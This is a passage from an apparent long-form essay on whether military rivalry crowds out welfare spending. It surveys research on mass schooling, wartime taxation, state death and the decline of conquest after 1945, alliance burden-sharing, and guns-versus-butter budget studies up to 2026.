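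A government that expects a war may also differ in other ways from one that does not, or may pick quarrels because it feels strong. In their 2014 draft, Aghion and colleagues tried to address this by using rivalries in a country's immediate neighbourhood, which its own government had less part in starting, and the results held. This makes the link between military threats and education investment more convincing but does not settle it. The draft's abstract describes education investments as increasing "in response to" threats, while the published version describes the two as "associated".

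The political scientist Agustina Paglayan instead argues, in articles from 2021 and 2022 and in her book *Raised to Obey* (2024), that rulers turned to mass schooling when they feared their own people. In her data, state primary schooling expanded mostly before democracy, and often after a civil war. France passed its first major primary school law in 1833, three years after a revolution. Chile's government defeated a provincial revolt in 1859 and passed a general law on primary education the next year. Paglayan finds that schooling then grew more in the provinces that had rebelled.

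The Chilean evidence is the most telling, because a government trying to prevent another revolt would have had reason to favour the rebel provinces, while one preparing recruits for a foreign war would have had no particular reason to do so. But Paglayan and Aghion's group may both be right, since they look at different dangers and teaching obedience helps against both. Frederick the Great wanted both docile peasants and soldiers, and his school regulations do not show which he wanted more.

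Whether foreign or domestic threats drove the spending matters for the larger argument. A school that keeps peasants quiet is still a means of strengthening the state, but the pressure to build it comes from inside the country, and a ruler with no foreign enemies would feel it too.

### Taxing the rich and insuring everyone

Tax rates are the best evidence that mass armies changed who paid for the state. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) tracks top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries. Countries that mobilised large armies in the First World War raised those rates steeply, and by much more than countries that stayed out. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Extending the vote to poorer men had little effect by comparison.

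Their explanation is about fairness. If the government conscripted the labour of ordinary men while factory owners profited from arms contracts, the left could demand that it "conscript wealth" as well. These governments' desperate need for money is a simpler explanation but an incomplete one, because need by itself would not favour one group of taxpayers over another. Britain had raised a great deal for earlier wars by taxing goods such as beer and candles.

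High top tax rates are good evidence of what voters would accept but weaker evidence of who paid, because people who were not rich paid too. In the Second World War, the United States extended its income tax from a minority of earners to most of the workforce.

The evidence is much less consistent for social insurance and welfare as a whole. *Warfare and Welfare* (2018), edited by Herbert Obinger, Klaus Petersen and Peter Starke, collects country studies and separates the effects of preparing for war, fighting it and recovering from it. War left widows and disabled men whom the state could not easily ignore, left tax systems able to pay for them, and put officials in charge of things they had never run before. The results varied by country. Japan, which was not a democracy, created a Ministry of Health and Welfare in 1938 after its army complained about the condition of recruits. The United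 States came out of the Second World War with generous benefits for veterans but no national health insurance, while Britain founded a health service for everyone in 1948.

Several of the main welfare programmes had little to do with recruits and owed more to labour movements, or to fear of them, than to military need. Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in Germany in the 1880s, in peacetime, largely to draw workers away from the socialists. Sweden created a pension scheme for almost its whole population in 1913, after a century of peace. New Zealand's Labour government passed its Social Security Act in 1938.

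Neutral countries are an imperfect test, however, because some of them also had to prepare for war. Switzerland fought in neither world war, but it called up hundreds of thousands of men to guard its borders in 1939 and compensated them for lost wages from a fund that workers and employers paid into. That fund became the model for the old-age insurance that Swiss voters approved in 1947. Sweden also kept a large army ready.

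In 1908, while Britain was building battleships against Germany, Parliament voted a pension of five shillings a week for poor people over seventy, who would never fight or work in an arsenal. The budget of 1909 raised taxes on high incomes and on land to pay for both, and it passed only after a constitutional fight with the House of Lords. This is evidence against the view that rivalry squeezes out spending of no military use, but Britain had enough untaxed wealth to afford both the ships and the pensions. One case doesn't show whether military budgets usually leave that much room in peacetime.

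### Who was left out

A government that values people for their fitness has less reason to help those it thinks will never be fit. One general told the British Committee that many of the men who came to enlist were "Rubbish". The Committee wanted to inspect and feed poor children, but it also proposed labour colonies for slum dwellers who could not meet its standard of decency, with powers to detain them by force. Their children could go to public nurseries, and a parent who did not pay for a child's keep might have to work off the debt.

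The plans for girls mainly prepared them to be mothers. The committee wanted compulsory cookery and hygiene lessons for older girls, and evening classes in feeding and caring for infants for those who had left school. It also wanted stricter enforcement of the rules that kept women out of factories just after childbirth.

Nazi Germany took this logic to its extreme. It gave loans to couples it considered healthy and of the right race, and under a 1933 law it forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people. Hitler dated his authorisation for killing disabled patients 1 September 1939, the day he invaded Poland, and officials counted the hospital beds and food that the killings saved. War does not fully explain such policies, since neutral Sweden also passed a sterilisation law in 1934 and applied it for decades.

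Black Americans served in segregated units, and they did not share equally in the benefits that Congress approved for veterans in 1944, because local officials and banks in the South controlled much of the money. Their service gave them a claim on the state, but they did not have enough votes to make it honor that claim.

Men fit enough to serve also suffered. About 1.4 million French soldiers died in the First World War, most of them young enough to have gone through Ferry's schools.

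## The decline of conquest after 1945 and the small welfare states

Between April and August 1940, Germany and the Soviet Union took over eight small neutral countries: Denmark, Norway, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All eight are independent today, and the Nordic and Benelux countries among them went on to build some of the world's most generous welfare states. If military competition selects against pure welfare spending, such welfare states could develop only where the threat of conquest had eased.

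### State death before and after 1945

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. This is broader than annexation, so she includes Paraguay, which its enemies occupied after 1870 but did not annex. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in total. Roughly a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so the same risk per state would have meant about one death a year in recent decades.

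Conquest has almost never eliminated a state since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. Fazal also counts some occupations that left borders unchanged as state deaths, such as the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq. Most states that have disappeared since 1945 did so by agreement, as when the two Yemens merged and Czechoslovakia split.

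Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others, while a state's power had only a tenuous link to its survival. This complicates the idea that conquest weeded out the weak. Each rival might leave the buffer alone if it could trust the other to do the same, but neither can credibly promise this, so each has a reason to seize it first. Poland and Korea both disappeared this way. A buffer state could be well governed and heavily taxed and still disappear, which weakens the pressure on rulers to give up welfare to survive.

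About half the states eliminated by force since 1816 later re-emerged. Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. Health, schooling and a sense of belonging might therefore help a nation survive conquest, even if they do not prevent it.

### Small seizures of territory

The political scientist Mark Zacher defined the territorial integrity norm as a ban on using force to change the borders between states. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), he found that forcible border changes had declined markedly over the previous half century. He counted some forty attempts in that period, few of which succeeded.

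Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, agrees that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but finds from more complete data that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, a strategy called the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The strategy can still fail, as it did when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet to take them back.

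Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises, covers 175 attempts to seize territory between 1918 and 2024. It attributes many of them to concern for image, domestic politics and the ambitions of officers. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, likewise argue that the value of the land seldom explains the seizures since 1945, and that they often stem from careerism within armies. If so, most of these seizures have little to do with the selection that bellicists describe, because land such as a barren ridge adds nothing to the winner's revenue.

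*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, gives a further reason to doubt that the norm protects states. Lemke adds "territorial contenders", groups that control land without international recognition, to the usual list of states. He finds that in the developing world, contenders became less likely to die after 1945, but recognised states, which the norm is supposed to protect, did not. Few states there were independent before 1945, which may be why he finds no decline for recognised states. Lemke also counts a contender's capture of the government as a state death, which is unconventional, as the peace researcher Kristian Skrede Gleditsch points out in a review of the book.

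### Why conquest declined

Scholars have attributed the decline of conquest to the norm against it, nuclear weapons, American power and trade. The timing does not help separate these causes, because the United Nations Charter, the atomic bomb, American predominance and the reopening of world trade all came within a few years of one another.

The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 and installed a friendlier government, but it claimed no Hungarian land. It traded little with the West and was not under American control, so neither trade nor American enforcement explains why it left the border unchanged. The norm against conquest might explain this, although a puppet government gave Moscow most of what annexation would have, and the difference was small for Hungarians.

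Nuclear weapons discourage wars between the states that have them, and between those states' allies, but they have not stopped small seizures. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982, and Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, when both it and India had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Fazal notes that no coalition has gone to Ukraine's rescue as one did for Kuwait, and that Russia, unlike Iraq, is a nuclear power. Trade gives states access to resources without conquest, but European states traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war.

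The strongest direct evidence is for American power as an explanation of the decline, because the United States organised the one large campaign that reversed an annexation. Fazal's *State Death* treats the norm against conquest as a constraint that the United States imposed, which implies that conquest could return if American power or preferences changed. Altman thinks the real constraint is against aggression likely to cause a war, which would make the decline of conquest a symptom of the decline of war. His data fit that view better than the view that a taboo protects every border. In both Fazal's and Altman's accounts, a small state's safety depends on what powerful states are willing to fight about.

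Rulers used this safety in very different ways. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire. Like the African presidents Herbst described, he had no need to defend his borders, and he concentrated on enriching himself. In Frederic Lane's terms, Mobutu kept the surplus as tribute. Where voters and unions had power over the budget, much of the surplus went to them.

### Seizures and threats since 2014

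In 2014 Russia took Crimea from Ukraine with almost no fighting, a fait accompli on a large scale. In 2022 it tried to take Kyiv, and that September it declared four more provinces annexed, although it fully controlled only Luhansk. The UN General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5. At the start of 2026 Russia held almost a fifth of Ukraine, but Ukraine had kept its government, its army and control of its foreign policy.

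RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) presents Russia's attempt to conquer a whole country as an outlier and warns that recognizing its gains might tempt others. Fazal similarly argued in 2022 that a limited violation that is accepted might do more lasting damage than a large one that is rejected.

Other governments have taken or claimed land. Azerbaijan recaptured Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023, and almost all of its roughly 100,000 Armenians fled. International law regarded the region as Azerbaijani, so no recognised state died, but Nagorno-Karabakh was a contender in Lemke's sense. Israeli troops entered a UN buffer zone in Syria in December 2024. Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in 2025. In 2023 Venezuela held a referendum on claiming much of Guyana. It based the claim on old agreements and ignored later rulings by the International Court of Justice, according to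 the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

The largest change was in American policy. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out force to gain Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, or the Panama Canal. He also talked of taking over Gaza and making Canada an American state. A year later American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, though the United States claimed no Venezuelan land. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argue that Trump's threats challenge a principle that goes back to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. An unfulfilled threat is weaker evidence of the principle's decline than an annexation, but most small states had assumed that the United States would never threaten to take territory.

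### The neutral states of 1940

Denmark and Norway favoured welfare over arms in the 1930s. Denmark reformed its social insurance in 1933, and Norway introduced old-age pensions in 1936. When Germany attacked on 9 April 1940, Denmark surrendered within hours. Norway held out for two months with Allied help. Old coastal guns near Oslo sank the cruiser *Blücher* on the first morning, which gave the king and the government time to escape.

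Spending less on pensions and more on defence would probably not have kept Denmark and Norway independent. Belgium mobilised about 600,000 men, from a population roughly twice Denmark's, and surrendered after 18 days. Poland had spent heavily on its army and fell in about five weeks. Denmark could not have afforded to match Germany's military budget. At most, a stronger Danish or Norwegian force might have made invasion more difficult, and Germany might have invaded anyway for the sake of the Norwegian coast and the iron ore that passed through it.

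In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which agreed, and territory from Finland, which refused. Finland lost the war that followed, along with about a tenth of its land, but kept its independence. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in August 1940, and in June 1941 it deported roughly 40,000 of their people in about a week. Resistance helped Finland stay independent, though so did its forests, lakes and harsh winter. Its experience suggests that a small state can sometimes make itself too difficult to annex even when it cannot win the war.

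### Why small allies pay less

Denmark, Norway and the Benelux countries gave up neutrality in 1949 and joined NATO, whose members agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. This security guarantee, a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, changed how much they needed to spend on defense.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argue that deterrence is a public good within an alliance, because forces that deter an attack on the alliance benefit every member, whoever pays. Suppose an alliance has two members, which they call Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a unit of forces costs 1, and that when the alliance has *Q* units in total, one more is worth 30/*Q* to Big Atlantis and 10/*Q* to Little Atlantis. Each country buys forces until another unit is worth less to it than it costs.

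| | Big Atlantis buys | Little Atlantis buys |
|---|---|---|
| Each defends itself alone | 30 | 10 |
| Allied, each decides for itself | 30 | 0 |
| Allied, sharing the cost of every unit 3 to 1 | 30 | 10 |

Once Big Atlantis has bought 30 units, another is worth only a third of its cost to Little Atlantis, which therefore buys none. Little Atlantis is now safer than it was alone and has 10 units of money left over for pensions. But the alliance as a whole has too little defence, because another unit would be worth its full cost to Big Atlantis and a third of its cost to Little Atlantis, so its combined value would exceed its cost. If they split the cost of each unit, with Big Atlantis paying three quarters, both want a total of 40. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended percentage sharing of this kind and thought lecturing small allies about fairness would achieve little.

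Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO members with larger economies devoted larger shares of their resources to defence in the 1960s. The result is less extreme in practice than in the table, because a country that gets some defence free is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on more defence. Small allies also paid something. Norway and the Netherlands spent around 3 per cent of national income on defence for much of the Cold War, and this understates their contribution because their conscripts cost the budget less than their labour was worth. "Cheap riders" therefore describes them better than "free riders". The term comes from the title of *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008), a critique of the theory.

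### What protected states give up

The political scientist David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that a subordinate state accepts the dominant state's having some authority over its policies in return for order and security, a concession that defence budgets do not show. He measures this authority in security matters by the number of American troops in a country and by whether it has allies of its own. He finds that subordinate states spend less on defence, trade more and are more likely to join American-led wars.

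Denmark fits his account. In 1951 it let the United States run bases in Greenland. In 1957 its prime minister secretly raised no objection to American nuclear weapons there, although Denmark publicly refused to have them on its soil. Danes learned this only in 1995. Denmark later joined the invasion of Iraq and lost about as many soldiers per head in Afghanistan as the United States. Norway kept more autonomy, refusing foreign bases in peacetime from 1949. Finland stayed outside NATO and made concessions to the power it feared, the Soviet Union, by avoiding policies that Moscow would have seen as hostile.

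Costa Rica went further than any of them. José Figueres, who had just won a civil war, abolished the army on 1 December 1948, and the constitution of 1949 bans a permanent one. He had domestic reasons, since an army could have overthrown him. Within days, exiles invaded from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the other American states under the Rio Treaty, a mutual-defence pact, and their diplomats got Nicaragua to stop supporting the invasion. When exiles invaded again in 1955, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter aircraft for a dollar each.

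The government put much of what it saved into schools and health care. In a 2018 working paper called *A Farewell to Arms*, Alejandro Abarca and Suráyabi Ramírez estimated that the economy grew faster after Costa Rica abolished its army than it would have otherwise, though the country changed much else at the same time. Costa Rica also kept some independence from the United States, its protector. In the 1980s, Americans helping Nicaraguan rebels used a secret airstrip in the north of the country. President Óscar Arias closed it and negotiated a regional peace plan that Washington disliked. Costa Rica could defy the United States on an important question without an army, but only because Washington did not think the question worth an invasion.

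### Armed neutrals

Sweden and Switzerland show that a country does not need a security guarantee to survive or to be generous to its citizens. In the Second World War both armed heavily and made concessions to Germany. Sweden sold it iron ore and let German soldiers on leave cross the country by train. Switzerland bought German gold and sold Germany weapons. Germany had little to gain from invading either while it was getting much of what it wanted.

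After the war, Sweden built one of the world's largest air forces, researched an atomic bomb and spent 4 to 5 per cent of national income on defence in the 1950s. In the same decade it introduced compulsory health insurance and voted for generous earnings-related pensions. Switzerland kept a militia of some 600,000 men from a population of about six million. Its welfare state developed later than Sweden's.

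This evidence partly supports Olson and Zeckhauser. Sweden spent a larger share of its income on arms than Denmark did, as one would expect of a country that could not count on allies. But Sweden was not entirely alone. A government commission reported in 1994 that Swedish officers had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war. The Norwegian and Danish coasts also made it harder for an attacker to reach Sweden from the west. Still, Swedish taxpayers who had agreed to fund a large army also agreed to fund a large welfare state.

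### Open markets and harsher innovators

Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) explains why small European countries chose to spend so much on their citizens. Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland were too small to make everything they needed and too weak to set the terms of trade. Protecting old industries would have provoked retaliation from bigger economies, so the small states let foreign competition close factories and compensated the workers who lost their jobs, through bargaining among governments, employers and unions. The left and the right remembered the Depression and the war, and believed it was too dangerous to fight each other.

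Much of this spending was instrumental in the sense used earlier. Workers who can count on benefits and retraining have less reason to oppose an open economy, and an open economy made these countries rich. States were thus still competing, through markets instead of armies. In 1998 the economist Dani Rodrik found in a large sample of countries that more open economies tended to have bigger governments. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg replied in the same year that country size might explain both, since small countries trade more and spread the fixed costs of government over fewer people.

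Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier suggested in 2012 that the small welfare states might also depend on other countries for new technology. In the model in their paper, *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, entrepreneurs advance technology only if success pays far better than failure. A "cutthroat" country with large rewards and weak insurance advances the frontier, and every other country can copy its technology. This lets the others be "cuddly", with smaller rewards and stronger insurance. They end up somewhat poorer but grow at the same rate, and their citizens may be better off because they face less risk.

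Suppose that technology grows by 2 per cent a year with a cutthroat leader and by 1.2 per cent without one. After fifty years, the cutthroat leader's income is 2.7 times its starting level. A follower that stays at 80 per cent of the leader's income reaches 2.2 times that same starting level. If the leader had turned cuddly, its income would have reached only 1.8 times that level, so the follower is better off when the leader stays cutthroat. The leader cannot copy the follower without slowing growth for both.

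The model is logically sound, but the evidence that the Nordic countries fit it is weak. Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä replied in 2012 that the Nordic countries were not clearly less innovative than the United States, and pointed to patents and research spending. Sweden spends more than 3 per cent of its national income on research. A safety net may also encourage people to start companies, because they lose less if they fail. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier left Scandinavia out of the title when they published the model in a journal in 2017.

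### How reliable the guarantees are

The text of a guarantee can leave doubt about whether allies would fight. Article 5 of the NATO treaty obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be war. In *The Future of Conquest*, Altman adds that alliances designed against large invasions may not cover small pieces of territory. He emphasizes tripwire forces, small allied units whose deaths would probably draw their own government into a war. The United States had no such forces in Ukraine, Georgia or many of the places where it might clash with China. NATO has kept multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states since 2017, but Britain, Canada and Germany lead them.

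In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine for about a week to press it to negotiate. Ukraine had no treaty guarantee, so the pause was little direct evidence about NATO. The dispute over Greenland bore more directly on the alliance. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight allied European countries that had supported Denmark there. He dropped the threat within days, after saying that he would not use force. A month earlier the Danish Defence Intelligence Service had warned that the United States no longer ruled out using military force even against allies. Tilly had compared rulers to racketeers because of how they treated their own subjects, but the comparison now fitted how the United States treated its allies.

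The Atlantis example shows how doubt affects a small ally. Suppose Little Atlantis must choose its forces before it knows whether Big Atlantis will come to its aid. If it is certain of help, it buys nothing. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that no help will come, it buys 1.4 units, and at 50 per cent it buys 5.8, more than half of what it would buy alone. Doubt can therefore remove much of what a guarantee saves a welfare state, even if no one has broken the guarantee.

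Other evidence suggests that the American commitment is weaker but still real. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 gave Europeans the main responsibility for their own conventional defence, with more limited American support. But in December 2025 Congress had voted to restrict the president's power to cut American forces in Europe below 76,000. Finland and Sweden, which had no guarantee during the Cold War, joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. Denmark extended conscription to women in 2025.

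## Whether military spending crowds out social spending, 1945 to 2026

As European governments grow less sure of American help, they are spending more on defence and must find the money for it. Economists call the choice between military and other spending "guns versus butter". Budgets since 1945 record both kinds of spending each year, so they allow a fairly direct test of the claim that military competition crowds out social spending.

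### How much a state has to arm

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide their income between arms and things they value for their own sake, and then decide whether to attack. A conqueror takes over the loser's income and no longer needs an army. Under certain conditions, the model has an equilibrium in which neither state attacks. In the peaceful equilibrium that is best for both, each state arms just enough to make its rival prefer peace.

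A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Each state has an income of 100 a year. A conqueror would have 160 a year, which is both incomes less the lasting damage from the war, and the loser would have nothing. An attack on an unarmed rival succeeds nine times in ten, and each unit the rival spends on arms lowers that chance by two percentage points. (A fuller model would also count the attacker's own arms.)

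| Each state's arms | Yearly consumption in peace | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected yearly consumption from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 144 |
| 10 | 90 | 70% | 112 |
| 20 | 80 | 50% | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 30% | 48 |

When each state spends 20 percent of its income on its army, neither gains by attacking, so both keep the peace. They give up that income every year for armies they never use. If a new weapon made attacks five percentage points more likely to succeed at every level of spending, each state would need to spend about 23.6 percent, leaving both poorer.

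A state in this position has no reason to go beyond 20, because states in Powell's model do not want to be stronger than deterrence requires. Competition therefore sets a minimum for military spending but does not force pure welfare spending down to zero.

James Fearon's 2018 article "Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy" adds another reason to arm. In his model, a stronger army also helps a state get its way in disputes short of war, so each state has a reason to arm more than deterrence requires. If this pushes both states in the example up to 30, and they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can agree to go back to 20 and punish cheating by returning to 30. They cannot agree on 15, because an attack would then bring 96 a year and peace only 85. Repeated dealing can therefore lower arms, but not to zero. Both sides still lose some consumption because no authority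 above them can enforce disarmament, and Fearon calls this loss the costs of anarchy.

In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model and argues that a larger offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. The example, by contrast, suggests that weapons favouring the attacker always leave everyone worse off.

Powell and Fearon both assume that arms deter, but the evidence for this is modest. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) cites research by Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro which found that higher defence spending was followed by a small, lasting decline in conflict over the long term but no change in the short term.

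### Four ways to pay

A government can pay for more arms by raising taxes, borrowing, cutting other spending, or using the extra revenue from economic growth. Suppose a government raises defence spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP. It spends 21 per cent of GDP on social programmes, about the average for rich countries, and collects 40 per cent of GDP in revenue. Its economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year.

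| If all the money comes from | The cost is |
|---|---|
| Social spending | A cut of about 7 per cent (1.5 out of 21) |
| Taxes | Tax bills almost 4 per cent higher (1.5 out of 40) |
| Borrowing | About 15 points of GDP in extra public debt after ten years, before interest |
| Growth | No real increase in social spending for about five years |

Military spending can also pay for part of itself by raising output. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, argues in *Guns and Growth* that military build-ups have not traditionally come entirely at the expense of private consumption. The IMF estimates that each extra unit of defence spending raises output by about one unit. If the government collects 40 per cent of that output in tax, it would recover about two-fifths of what it spent. The gain is smaller for countries that buy their weapons abroad, and members of the European Union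 import as much as 80 per cent of their military equipment.

Economists disagree about how much a government should borrow for a military build-up. In Robert Barro's 1979 model, it should borrow for a short build-up and tax for a long one, because steady tax rates do less damage than fluctuating ones. In Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey's 1983 model, the government borrows the whole amount however long the build-up lasts, and lenders bear much of the cost through lower returns.

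### What governments did

The earliest studies used American budgets. In "Who Pays for Defense?" (1969), the political scientist Bruce Russett found that private consumption lost most when military spending rose, though investment, education and health lost as well. His figures began in 1939, so the Second World War strongly affected his results. He re-examined the question in 1982 and found no consistent trade-off between defence and federal spending on health and education.

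William Domke, Richard Eichenberg and Catherine Kelleher also found no general trade-off between defence and welfare spending in "The Illusion of Choice" (1983), which compared the United States, Britain, France and West Germany between 1948 and 1978. Alex Mintz suspected that there was a trade-off but that it didn't show up in budget totals, since a pay rise for soldiers and a missile programme affect the rest of a budget differently. In 1989 he split American defence and welfare spending into their parts and still found no general trade-off. Two years later, he and Chi Huang argued that military spending did reduce education spending, but gradually, by lowering investment and so slowing economic growth.

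In "Buttery Guns and Welfare Hawks" (2011), Guy Whitten and Laron Williams examined the role of the governing party. They argued that a party's view of welfare is separate from its view of military power, so a single left-right scale confuses the two. A government that favours welfare may be willing to spend on defence because barracks and shipyards provide jobs. Some military spending therefore also serves as a form of welfare, especially in a town that depends on a shipyard.

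Studies of many countries reach different results depending on which countries they include. Eric Lin, Hamid Ali and Yu-Lung Lu (2015) found that in rich democracies military spending rose along with spending on health and education. Fan Hongli, Liu Wenbin and Peter Coyte (2018) studied nearly 200 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that faster growth in military spending went with slower growth in public spending on health, especially in poorer countries.

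*Guns and butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) has the longest record, with central government budgets for 20 countries from 1870 to 2022. It identifies 114 military booms and finds little evidence that governments cut social spending when they rearmed. Governments financed wartime booms mostly with debt, and smaller peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. Tax rates and revenues stayed higher for 15 years or more. In a podcast, *Guns and Butter*, Phillips and Trebesch (2026) put the rise in top income tax rates at 10 to 15 points over the decade after a boom. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's finding that mass mobilisation raised taxes on the rich, though top rates also rose after booms that never led to a war.

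The Kiel study covers only central governments, but in federations such as the United States and Germany, states and towns pay for most schools. Its data might show a cut in grants to them, but would not show a school that a town closed because local tax receipts had fallen.

Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *How governments finance and defund military spending*, used data from 167 countries to estimate how governments pay for each extra percentage point of GDP spent on the military. The table gives their results. The borrowing figure for high-debt countries is what remains after taxes and cuts. The last column applies each pattern to the rise in military spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP.

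| | Borrowing | Higher taxes | Cuts in civilian spending | Loss to a social budget of 21% of GDP if it bore all the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 62% | 20% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Low-debt countries | 75% | 11% | 14% | 1.0% |
| High-debt countries | 41% | 33% | 26% | 1.9% |

On these averages, social spending falls by at most about a quarter of the 7 per cent cut needed to fund a build-up from social spending alone. But Bolouri and colleagues also found that larger build-ups bring deeper cuts to civilian spending, so the averages are a poor guide to very large build-ups.

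They also found that civilian budgets gain more from disarmament than they lose from rearmament. When the military share fell by ten points, the civilian share rose by five, but when the military share rose by ten points, the civilian share fell by less than two. According to *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, world military spending as a share of GDP nearly halved after the Cold War from its 1970 to 1990 peak. The IMF (1997) studied the ten developing countries that cut their armies most between 1985 and 1992. In the seven with data, social spending rose by an average of 2.1 points of GDP, even though several governments were sharply reducing their total budgets.

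### Why the findings conflict

The IMF chapter of 2026 explains much of the disagreement, because it covers poor countries and civil wars as well as rich countries at peace. It counts 215 defence booms in 164 countries since 1946, 88 per cent of them in emerging or developing economies. The average boom lasted more than two and a half years and raised defence spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP, without a fall in social spending. The main source of money was borrowing in 39 per cent of booms, taxes and other revenue in 35 per cent, and cuts to other spending in 26 per cent.

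When a government funded a military spending boom mainly through cuts, non-defence spending excluding interest fell by more than 20 per cent in real terms within three years. Social spending fell by about 1 percentage point of GDP, or about 7 per cent in real terms in the advanced economies. These falls partly reflect the IMF's method, which selected these booms for their cuts. It is more informative that the cuts reached schools and health care as well as pensions and benefits, so these governments did not clearly spare instrumental welfare spending.

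War on a country's own soil made the largest difference. In those wars, public debt rose by about 14 percentage points of GDP, and real social spending fell however the government paid for the fighting. In peacetime military spending booms, on average, social spending did not fall and the ratio of debt to GDP did not rise. War also destroys factories and reduces tax revenue, so some of the fall in social spending after an invasion would have happened without the extra military spending.

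Researchers also define a military boom differently. In *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025), a boom begins when military spending as a share of GDP grows by 6.8 per cent a year for two years running. A country that went from 2 to 2.28 per cent would qualify, and it could fund the increase without cutting pensions. The IMF's *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026) requires a rise of a full percentage point of GDP. According to its annexes, a version of Marzian and Trebesch's rule would have produced 329 booms instead of 215.

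Causes that affect arms and welfare together are harder to deal with. Defence spending tends to rise after good years for growth and revenue. When oil income pays for tanks and hospitals in the same year, spending on both rises, which can hide crowding out, since the government might have built more hospitals without the tanks. Libya armed itself with oil income in this way after 1969. To find booms in defence spending with causes outside the economy, the IMF's researchers asked GPT-5, an AI language model, to classify the reasons for 116 peacetime booms, and checked its answers by hand. They kept 59 that arose from foreign threats or alliances and used them to estimate effects on output. Their findings on social spending, however, rest on all the booms, and the IMF advises caution in reading them as cause and effect.

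Whether military spending crowds out social spending also depends on the state of the economy. West Germany rebuilt its army between 1955 and 1963 with little pain, because tax revenue was growing quickly and the government could redirect money it had been spending on hosting allied troops. *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) found that in the United States since the Second World War, military spending and payments to households rose together in recessions, usually on borrowed money. When the economy was growing, cuts in military spending were followed by higher payments. A study that covers mostly recession years could easily miss this trade-off. *Guns, Butter, and Growth* (2020), also on the United States, argues that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they ignored how presidents chose to pay for military spending. President Truman, for example, paid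 for the Korean War mainly with taxes, and the average tax rate on capital rose by more than 10 percentage points to 62 per cent.

Military spending can also crowd out social spending without any cuts. In the mid-1930s, Britain had debts above 150 per cent of GDP and unemployment above 10 per cent. According to Marzian and Trebesch, it stopped increasing spending on education and social affairs to favour the armed forces. Their figures show no cut in social spending, but schools and benefits still got less than they would have in a more peaceful decade. Marzian and Trebesch draw a different lesson. They argue that the Treasury's insistence on a balanced budget left Britain unprepared for Germany, and that Europe should now borrow to rearm. Their brief argues for a policy, but the events it describes do show that a government can put its lenders' confidence ahead of both its safety and its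 welfare budget.

The studies give limited support to the idea that military competition selects against welfare spending. The trade-off is clearest where a state has the smallest margin of safety because it is fighting on its own territory, is poor, or is already deep in debt. Elsewhere, taxpayers have mostly paid for both. Most of the rich countries in these studies also had American protection, which kept their military spending low enough to make this possible.

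### Rearmament since 2022

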